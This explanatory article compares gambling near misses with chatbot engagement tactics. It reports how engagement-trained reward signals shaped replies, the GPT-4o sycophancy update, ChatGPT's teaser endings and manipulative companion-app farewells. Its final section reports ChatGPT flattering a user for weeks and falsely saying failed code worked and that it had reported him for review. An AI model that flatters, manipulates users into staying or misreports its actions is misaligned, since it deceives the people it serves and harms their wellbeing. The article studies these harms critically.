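Jin and Yin's results suggest how this might work. Their students pressed a key to stop a moving pointer, although the software had already fixed where it would stop. After near misses, they agreed more strongly that pressing a little earlier or later would have won (5.9 out of 7, versus 3.7 after full misses). They were also slightly more confident of winning the next round (5.0 versus 4.5). But they gave these ratings only once, after 384 rounds, so the ratings may reflect how they thought a near miss should feel.

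Skill learning best explains the role of personal choice, and frustration best explains the faster play. More than one process may be at work, and the design of the game may affect which is stronger.

### Learning to call a near miss "almost" or "loss"

If a near miss motivates people partly because of what they think it means, changing its meaning should change its effect. Several researchers have tried this with a method called matching-to-sample. The person sees one item, the sample, at the top of a screen and picks the item below that goes with it. The computer signals whether each choice is right, so the person learns the pairs by trial and error.

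Grant and Provost (2025), in *Derived Relations and Attentional Bias for Near-Misses in Slot Machines*, taught people to match words and pictures to abstract shapes. One stage used the words "win", "almost" and "loss", and another used pictures of wins, near misses and full misses. For one group, the same shape went with both "almost" and the near-miss pictures. For the other, one shape linked near misses to "loss" and another linked full misses to "almost".

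This training never taught the word and the picture as a pair. A final test without feedback checked whether participants had made the connection themselves, which psychologists call a derived relation. All 24 passed.

In the original experiment of this kind, Dixon, Nastally, Jackson and Habib (2009) asked people to rate how close pictures of slot-machine results were to a win. Nastally and Dixon (2010) report in *The Effect of Relational Training on the Near-Miss Effect* that the 10 of 16 participants who mastered the training rated a near miss lower after learning to link it with "loss". Tan (2021) confirmed in *Investigating the Role of Language in Slot Machine Gambling* that the training changes what people say a near miss means.

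These ratings are open to demand effects, which occur when people work out what the experimenter expects and act accordingly. Someone who has just learned to match a picture with "loss" can easily guess how to rate it. Tan and colleagues (2015) therefore measured which machine people chose. According to Grant and Provost, people who had learned "almost" were more likely to choose a machine with near misses than people who had learned "loss". Choices are better evidence than ratings because choosing a machine is part of gambling, but people who have guessed the experiment's purpose can adjust their choices too.

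Nastally and Dixon also measured choices, but their evidence is much weaker. They taught six students to associate the colour of a near-miss machine with "worse than". The median share of spins on that machine fell from 61% to 32%, but only four of the six students played it less. If each student had been equally likely to play it more or less, four or more would have played it less about a third of the time. Nastally and Dixon say the results were not much better than chance.

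Grant and Provost measured eye movements, which are harder to adjust deliberately. Their 24 recreational gamblers, 12 in each group, played a simulated slot machine before and after the training. On near misses, two matching symbols appeared on the winning line and the third was just above or below it. The researchers recorded how often and for how long players looked towards that third symbol during 36 near misses.

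| Group | Looks before | Looks after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned "almost" | 10.2 | 14.2 | 489 ms | 760 ms |
| Learned "loss" | 11.3 | 6.0 | 646 ms | 451 ms |

The two groups changed in opposite directions, and differences this large would be very unlikely if the labels had no effect (p < .001 for both measures). One of the paper's other statistics looks wrong. Grant and Provost report a very large F value (101.5) for the overall difference in viewing time between the groups, but averaged over both sessions the groups differed by only about 76 milliseconds, with standard deviations of around 300. The result for the opposite changes is consistent with the averages, so this apparent error does not undermine the main finding.

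The experiment had 12 people in each group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The players used $100 of virtual credit and competed for a place in a ranking, so they had no money of their own to lose. They could bet 30 cents or a dollar on each spin, but Grant and Provost analysed only eye movements, so the paper doesn't show whether "almost" led to larger bets. Players may also have looked at a symbol for longer out of curiosity or a habit from the training, rather than a stronger wish to gamble. Grant and Provost's suggestion that relabelling near misses could help treat gambling problems goes well beyond these results.

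The two groups also differed in what they called full misses. The "loss" group had learned to call them "almost", which goes against ordinary usage and may have confused them. Teaching a group to call both kinds of miss "loss" would have described a slot machine more accurately.

### When a chatbot says "almost"

These experiments make it plausible that the word "almost" can change how someone sees the same failure. A chatbot that describes a failed program repair as "almost there" might therefore make the user more hopeful than one that reports only that the program still crashes. The effect could be stronger than in the laboratory, because the user has no slot-machine reels to check the word against, or weaker, because a user who has heard "almost" five times may stop believing it.

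None of this shows that a progress claim would keep the user going for longer. The experiments on labels measured ratings, choices and eye movements, and Stange and Dixon's result suggests that an urge may not affect behaviour. *Emergent slot machine gambling* (Hoon, 2012) provides the closest evidence on persistence. It found that people gambled for longer after being given inaccurate rules about a machine's chance of paying out than after being given accurate ones. The inaccurate rules were about the odds, so they are more like a chatbot's false promise that the next attempt will probably work than a description of how close the last attempt came.

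Two other results suggest when a claim of progress might have more effect, if they apply to chatbots at all. Near misses motivated Clark's students only when they had made the choice themselves, so "almost" may work better on a user who directs the work than on one who leaves everything to the chatbot. Near misses also made people value a machine more when it rarely paid out, so "almost" may encourage someone whose chatbot usually fails but disappoint someone used to getting a working answer the first time.

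Teaching people to think "loss" instead of "almost" would also suit chatbot users less well than slot machine players. A programmer who learned to treat every failed attempt as a loss might abandon a fix that needed only one more correction.

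## Chatbots trained on users' reactions: Chai and GPT-4o

If users react well to the word "almost", a chatbot trained on their reactions could learn to use it even when it isn't true. Two companies have described what happened when they used users' reactions to train a chatbot. In 2023, Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial characters, published an experiment on getting users to chat for longer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users.

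Neither company reported looking for progress claims or anything else like a near miss, so the two cases are indirect evidence. They show that developers have rewarded chatbots for pleasing people and keeping them talking, but not that this made any chatbot say "almost" more often.

### Chai's experiment

Chai's chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) assumed that people who find the replies captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. Paying people to rank replies is slow and expensive, so the researchers took their training labels mostly from what users did.

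One label depended on whether the conversation went on. If the chatbot sent N replies in a conversation, the last K counted as failures and the earlier ones as successes:

label of reply i = 1 if i ≤ N − K, otherwise 0

With ten replies and K = 2, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. Another label gave a reply a 0 if the user pressed the button to regenerate it and a 1 if not. The researchers also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

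The continuation label does not reflect why a conversation ended. If a user says goodnight because it is late, the last two replies count as failures. An answer that leaves the user with nothing more to ask also counts as a failure. A reply that leaves something unfinished counts as a success if the user keeps writing.

The researchers then trained a reward model, itself a small language model, to predict these labels. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot was a version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that the researchers had trained further on novels, and they did not use the reward model to retrain it.

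This is a milder kind of optimisation than retraining, because it can only pick from what the chatbot already writes. It can still change what users see a good deal. Suppose that one candidate in ten ends with a question, and that the reward model always scores such replies highest. The share of replies ending with a question then rises from 10% to 34%:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

The same sum would apply to progress claims if the reward model had learned to favour them.

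Irvine and colleagues evaluated the system with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what they do. Most measured conversation length over about 12 hours. With 12 million labelled replies, a reward model trained on the continuation label made conversations 51% longer than they were without a reward model, and one trained on the regeneration label made them 21% longer. The largest gain reported in the abstract is 70%.

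A longer test followed new users for 30 days, comparing three reward models with none.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would have returned on day 30 anyway, a 30% gain brings the figure to 13%.

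The label that lengthened conversations the most increased return visits the least. The difference in return visits between the first two rows is only about twice its margin of error, so the true difference could be smaller. Still, conversation length and return visits are evidently distinct enough that a company that trains for one may get little of the other.

The result for the regeneration label also fits poorly with the comparison to slot machines. Chai treated every press of the regenerate button, the chat's version of a slot machine's lever, as a failure. Users then regenerated about 8% fewer replies, and more users came back. If uneven replies kept people coming back the way a variable-ratio schedule is supposed to, removing some of the bad ones should have made people less likely to return. The star-rating results fit the comparison poorly too. A reward model that learned to avoid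 one- and two-star replies lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one that learned to pick out four-star replies made little difference.

On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but about 500 had more than 5,000. A few conversations that long can distort an average, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This is statistically reasonable, but it excludes the longest conversations, where compulsive use is most likely to show up.

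The researchers did not analyse what the favoured replies said, so the gains could have come from better stories, more questions, more flattery or more cliffhangers. They also did not measure whether longer conversations left people happier, lonelier or short of sleep. The paper is visibly unfinished, with the letter X in place of a few numbers.

### Later experiments at Meta

GPT-J is tiny by today's standards, and the 2023 paper can't show how Chai trains its chatbots now. But Meta has published two more recent accounts of similar methods.

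In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot users would mark with a heart emoji. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers combined the model's score with scores for helpfulness and safety and then, unlike Chai, retrained the chatbot itself. They compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

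| Weight given to hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart as they leave, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have received a heart. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye to people who were not leaving. Both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

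Chai's continuation label would discourage goodbyes, since they usually end a conversation. Yet Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot in the following weeks. Two signals that both seem to measure engagement can therefore push a chatbot in opposite directions, so a chatbot trained on user reactions will not necessarily use false encouragement to keep people talking.

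The heart reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. A reward model with this weakness might score a false "you're almost there" as highly as a true one.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, measured by whether people used the characters and, if they did, how much. The main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions raised both measures, and the amount of use rose by up to 19%.

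The team also tried a signal very close to Chai's: whether the user wrote back within ten minutes. They used it and thumbs-up reactions to help choose training examples, but decided that user signals were too easy to exploit to serve as a direct reward. For instance, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

One of the eight versions had already shown the danger of optimizing too far for any reward model's scores. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 71% of the time. But users came no more often than before, and those who came used it about 3% less. Nie and colleagues tracked many features of the replies, including emojis and preachiness, but did not report whether people were better off for using the characters.

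### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update reached far more people than Chai's experiment, as ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two accounts of what went wrong, explains that several reward signals score each reply during training and that their balance shapes the finished model. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear.

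A small change in balance can have a large effect. Suppose that training combines two scores, with a weight of w on users' thumbs:

total = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

If an honest reply leads by one point on the main score and a flattering reply leads by two points on the thumbs score, the flattering reply wins once the thumbs score has more than a third of the total weight. Raising that weight from 30% to 35% would switch training from favouring honesty to favouring flattery. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's accounts give no weights, but they show how a seemingly minor change could reverse what the model learns.

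OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its other checks did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said it "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong call.

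*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes that decision in more detail. Four employees told the reporters that people in the A/B test preferred this version, which the company called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users and prolonged conversations too readily. According to the reporters, OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures than to this objection.

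In its longer account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but does not mention daily returns. The company made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful on users. If the employees are right, it chose which one to release partly on the basis of return visits, though nobody has reported that it used them as a reward in training. Chai chose among its four candidate replies in a similar way, but OpenAI was choosing between whole models.

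OpenAI finished releasing the HH update on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

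Telling someone that a hopeless idea has potential is similar to telling them that they are almost there, since both make success seem closer than it is. But the two could affect persistence differently. A writer may stop working on a weak draft after hearing that it is brilliant, while hearing that it is nearly right would give them a reason to write another. OpenAI's accounts don't report how often the model told users they were making progress or how long people kept trying at a task, so they can't show whether the update had either effect.

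It is also unclear how much of the flattery came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and published no test of the new rating signal alone. It called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a similar diagnosis from inside the company, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

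OpenAI was relying on users' preferences well before this update. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing the choices could make the model unsafe, but the engineers kept using them because GPT-4o was popular.

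Withdrawing HH therefore did not fully remove the tendency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed more than one recent update for making ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that one of these was the March version that OpenAI had just restored.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not say how it would measure that satisfaction. OpenAI made more specific promises in its second account. It would test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model that behaved badly, even if users in an A/B test liked it. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

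GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the standard model in August 2025, was less validating, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered it safer. But OpenAI said at launch that GPT-5's router, the component that chooses which model answers each request, keeps learning from signals that include how often users prefer a response.

Some people missed GPT-4o and complained that its replacement was cold. OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still used it daily. Their loyalty shows that they valued the model, but it does not show whether using it was good for them.

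### Attention, time and return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign of success. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

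Return visits are weaker evidence of usefulness than that suggests. Suppose ChatGPT fixes one programmer's bug on Monday, and the programmer returns on Tuesday with a new one. ChatGPT tells another programmer on Monday that the fix is almost working, and that programmer returns on Tuesday with the same bug. Each counts as one return. To distinguish them, OpenAI would have to know whether Monday's bug was fixed. In the same statement, OpenAI says it is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, but doesn't explain how.

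OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT would start suggesting breaks during long sessions. The company's safety researchers had proposed this months earlier, after a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since people who are already struggling may use ChatGPT more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and that the proposal lapsed until stories emerged of users in severe distress.

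Two months after the August statement, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI could meet this target through better answers as well as flattery, but the target also gives staff a reason to pick whichever version brings people back most often, as HH had in April.

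## Chatbot messages that hold something back: teasers and farewells

A chatbot can keep people talking by holding something back for the next message, as well as by flattering them. In March 2026, ChatGPT users complained that its answers kept ending in teasers, and a 2025 study found that companion apps often respond to a goodbye with a reason to stay. The complaints are only indirect evidence, because they don't show whether the teasers made anyone use ChatGPT for longer. The study's experiments give direct evidence that holding something back can prolong a chat. Neither case involves a near miss, since nobody has lost anything.

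### ChatGPT's teaser endings

On 7 March 2026, Reddit users began comparing examples of ChatGPT's teasers. When one user asked about the wolf cut, a shaggy haircut, ChatGPT ended its answer by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" but did not name it. It offered another user a life-changing hack that would take three minutes. According to MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, some users said the promised information never came or didn't exist. Within two days, people had posted several guides to making ChatGPT stop.

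In *Ask HN*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, the user cedarscarlett complained that almost every suggestion from GPT-5.3 hinted at what might go wrong without it. One offered "two small tweaks" that would stop a rewrite from leaving half of the old program behind. Earlier versions had just listed related topics. cedarscarlett admitted that some of the information was useful, but suspected OpenAI of using fear to keep people in the app. Others in the thread blamed advertising, which gives a company a reason to want people to use its product more.

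ChatGPT used teasers before GPT-5.3. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises an experiment by Lila Shroff of the Atlantic, in which ChatGPT offered one headache remedy after another, each supposedly quicker than the last.

OpenAI announced a fix on 16 March, 13 days after launching GPT-5.3 Instant. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company promised better follow-up tone and less "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

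"If you want" can also introduce an ordinary offer. In OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-5.3 Instant*, a sample reply estimates how far an arrow can fly, then offers a more detailed calculation if the user supplies the distance and the type of bow. The user knows what the chatbot is offering, and the calculation requires those details. The wolf-cut teaser, by contrast, leaves out the one fact the user would need to decide whether to continue, although the chatbot could have named the mistake in one more sentence.

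### What caused the teasers

OpenAI has not explained why ChatGPT wrote teasers, and it did not respond when MediaCat UK asked for comment. It was more open about its models' habit of mentioning goblins, which it investigated and linked to an optional "nerdy" personality, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

The best available evidence suggests that teasers come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before each conversation. In *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describes asking GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?" 450 times without a system prompt. This question had often produced teasers in ChatGPT, but none of the 450 answers contained one. If the answers are independent, the true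 rate of teasers in this setup is very likely below 0.7%. The researcher also found no teasers in 864 answers to other questions from eight OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. On the ChatGPT website, the researcher could still get a teaser about raking on 16 March, but not on 17 March.

The researcher also thinks that several ChatGPT models started writing teasers at once. That would fit a change to shared instructions better than separate training, but the researcher inferred the timing from Twitter posts and calls it speculative. The experiment also didn't test whether adding ChatGPT's instructions would bring the teasers back. OpenAI labelled a January entry in its release notes as a system prompt update, but didn't label the March entry that way. And a change in March 2026 can't explain the headache remedies example from September 2025.

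The researcher accepts that training may have made the teasers easy to trigger. MediaCat UK suggests that ChatGPT may have learned to use them more because people in testing asked follow-up questions after seeing them.

Chai's continuation label shows how that could happen. If a reply counts as a success only when two more replies follow it, an answer with a teaser succeeds when the user says yes, gets a tip that ends in another teaser, and says yes again. Shroff's conversation about headache remedies followed this pattern, but there is no evidence that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on such a label.

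It is also unclear whether later models still write teasers. OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 don't mention them again, and no known study has counted them in the models released since the spring. The Apollo recruit's test did include GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT two days after announcing the fix. The model wrote no teasers but often offered to do extra work, which invites another turn without holding anything back. It made such offers in 71% of its answers, compared with 19% for GPT-5.3 and 16% to 18% for three Anthropic models.

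### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps provide artificial friends and romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined what these apps do when someone tries to leave. In a preliminary study of three apps, they found nearly a quarter of real users said goodbye before leaving, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay.

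For the main survey, simulated users exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each of six apps. The abstract describes the 1,200 goodbyes as "real farewells", although simulated users sent them to real apps. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

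| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing. Including Flourish lowers the figure to 31%. An abstract of the same research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) gives the share only as "over one-third".

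Chai had the lowest rate of clingy goodbyes among the five ordinary companion apps, even though the company had published an experiment on training for longer conversations. Training for engagement therefore doesn't necessarily produce such goodbyes, although Chai may have changed its methods since 2023. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some of them may have been designed to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from training or from developers' instructions.

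They sorted the manipulative replies into six types. The examples below come from their later experiments, which used replies taken from the apps.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
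| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | (none used) | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. Some of these messages, such as "I exist solely for you", seem designed to make the user feel guilty. Oregon has banned guilt-inducing chatbot farewells to minors. The tactic most similar to ChatGPT's teasers is fear of missing out, which appeared in only about 6% of all replies from the five apps.

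### How much longer people stayed

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. People could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

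| Jessie's reply | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies kept people significantly longer than the friendly farewell. The study's most quoted result is that "one more thing" increased the number of messages by up to 14 times. The increase is that large partly because people who got a friendly farewell wrote almost nothing. The most effective reply gained about 82 seconds and three or four messages of around five words each. That could still matter to a company with many users. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that Replika and Chai have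 millions of active users.

Much of this extra use consisted of people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone had written back, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were going. In 43% the person was polite, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. But when the chatbot had said "one more thing", people showed curiosity in every conversation the researchers read, with replies such as "Sure what is it?"

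In a second experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either five or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. "One more thing" kept them longer than a neutral farewell, and the length of the earlier chat made no significant difference. The tactic evidently doesn't depend on a long relationship, but the experiments didn't test whether it would still work on someone who had heard it every evening for a month. They also provide little evidence about conversations lasting hours or weeks, for which chat logs are a better source.

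### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

To find out why people stayed, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants after the first experiment how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and whether they had expected to enjoy continuing. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a change in behaviour a change in a feeling can account for.

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after "one more thing". Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because an angry message is quick to write. One person responded to the restraint message with "weirdo...". Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effects.

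The second experiment shows the difference between curiosity and enjoyment most clearly. Both ratings were on a 100-point scale.

| Earlier chat | Jessie's reply | Curiosity | Expected enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Neutral farewell | 50 | 56 |
| 5 minutes | "One more thing" | 68 | 58 |
| 15 minutes | Neutral farewell | 52 | 58 |
| 15 minutes | "One more thing" | 68 | 57 |

The message that held something back made people more curious but didn't significantly change how much they expected to enjoy the rest of the chat. Curiosity seems to account for only a small part of the extra time, about six or seven seconds in the mediation analysis, and for about a quarter of an extra message. If "one more thing" had roughly the same total effect as in the first experiment, curiosity explains less than a tenth of that effect.

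Politeness may explain the rest. It is rude to walk away when someone says they have one more thing to tell you, and people may extend the same courtesy to a chatbot. The ratings could also be too crude to capture all the curiosity people felt. Participants also gave them after the chat ended, so some may have inferred that they were curious from the fact that they had stayed.

### The cost to the company

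A manipulative reply that prolongs a conversation could also make the user more likely to abandon the app later. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single goodbye exchange from an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 60 after pressure to respond, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after restraint. People were also more inclined to criticise the app publicly after the three manipulative replies than after the neutral one, and after neglect and restraint they more often thought the company should be legally liable.

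People recognised "One more thing" as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but their intention to leave was no higher, at 43. The tactic that kept people longest therefore also seemed to be among the least risky for companies, which gives them an obvious reason to prefer it.

This result may make the tactic look better than it is. The neutral reply was a rather cold "Okay. That's all for now", and "one more thing" might have looked worse beside a warmer farewell. Participants also saw the message only once, whereas ChatGPT's users saw teasers in answer after answer, and many found them irritating. According to the 2026 abstract from the HBS AI Institute, curiosity is less effective at keeping people chatting when they think the message is meant to manipulate them. Teasers may therefore stop working once users recognise the trick.

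### How curiosity differs from a near miss

A held-back message and a near miss can both make people want to continue without making the experience more pleasant. In a 2009 experiment by Clark and colleagues, students found near misses less pleasant than full misses but were keener to play after them. In the chatbot study, a "one more thing" message made people more curious, but they did not expect more enjoyment. That study measured only the pleasure people expected.

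Teasers and near misses make people want more for different reasons. De Freitas and colleagues draw on George Loewenstein's 1994 account of curiosity as a gap between what people know and what they want to know. With a teaser, the missing information already exists, or is supposed to, and the chatbot can supply it in the next message. After a near miss, the player has just failed to win a prize, and another spin may well fail too.

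Curiosity should therefore end when the answer arrives. A teaser about a haircut can extend the conversation by one turn, but the chatbot needs a new teaser to extend it again. A progress claim such as "you're almost there" can remain persuasive after several failures, because the user still hasn't reached the goal. A chatbot can prevent this curiosity by including the haircut tip in its first answer, but it can only resolve a user's wish to fix a broken program by helping to fix it.

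Some of the coding teasers combined the two. One offered "two small tweaks" that would "dramatically increase the success rate" of a rewrite. The message makes the user curious by not saying what the tweaks are. It also implies that success depends on only a small change, and if the tweaks fail, the chatbot can offer two more.

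## Chatbots that told users a breakthrough was close

A chatbot that always suggests another step can keep someone working on an idea that will never succeed. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical discovery that turned out to be worthless. Researchers have since analysed the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them.

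Both sources are indirect evidence. They show constant encouragement alongside very long use, but not that one caused the other. Nobody counted how often the chatbots told users they were close to a breakthrough.

### How the discovery grew

Brooks had no history of mental illness and had not finished high school. On 6 May, his young son showed him a video about pi, and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. OpenAI had begun withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update just over a week earlier. The New York Times later analysed the whole transcript in an article that DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. When Brooks questioned how physicists model the world, ChatGPT called his remark "incredibly insightful". It then described his vague idea about numbers that change over time as "revolutionary".

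Brooks had doubts. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. Setbacks also led to new tasks.

| Doubt or setback | ChatGPT's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional | "Not even remotely crazy", with a list of famous people who had no degree | He kept developing the theory |
| Programs meant to break encryption made little headway | It claimed they had worked | He warned security experts and government agencies |
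| Only one person replied, asking for proof | It said the others were silent because the findings were so serious | He feared surveillance and told a friend to keep quiet |
| The experts stayed silent, and he asked if he had imagined it all | "The work is sound" | He asked another chatbot |

ChatGPT also suggested next steps when nothing had gone wrong. According to Futurism, it helped Brooks choose the name "chronoarithmics" for his theory, then asked whether he was ready to start on the core principles. Later it proposed a levitation machine and gave him links to equipment he could buy.

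Little of this resembles a near miss. When the encryption programs failed, ChatGPT told Brooks that they had worked, not that they had nearly worked, so he was responding to a loss reported as a win. He didn't know enough about programming or cryptography to tell that the code had failed. The supposed win also gave him a duty to warn people, which may have kept him going more than any hope of success.

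Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcript with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) says that ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands and that signals from his future self proved he couldn't die. Adler also labelled messages automatically, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed for research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

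These figures measure agreement and praise, not claims of progress. OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*).

### How Brooks stopped

Brooks finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini's reply put the chance that the claims were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it wrote that the discovery wasn't real.

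Brooks then asked ChatGPT to tell OpenAI what had happened. It said it had done so, and when he came back a few hours later to ask about the report, it said the conversation was marked for human review. Adler confirmed with OpenAI that ChatGPT could not start such a review. This was also a false claim of progress, and it gave Brooks a reason to come back even though he no longer believed in the discovery.

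Another user, James, was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in the newspaper and recognised his own situation, according to Michigan Public (2026). Both men began to doubt their beliefs because of something outside the conversation. That fits the idea that encouragement had led them to persist, but by the time Brooks asked Gemini, he had also heard nothing from experts for weeks.

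The New York Times reporters tested whether other chatbots would have been more sceptical. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of up to 20 messages from the conversation and asked each to write the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. Gemini had been blunt when Brooks presented the whole story in one message, so the conversation's history seems to strongly affect how a chatbot replies. But the excerpts already contained ChatGPT's encouragement, so the test can't show how either chatbot would have treated Brooks from the start.

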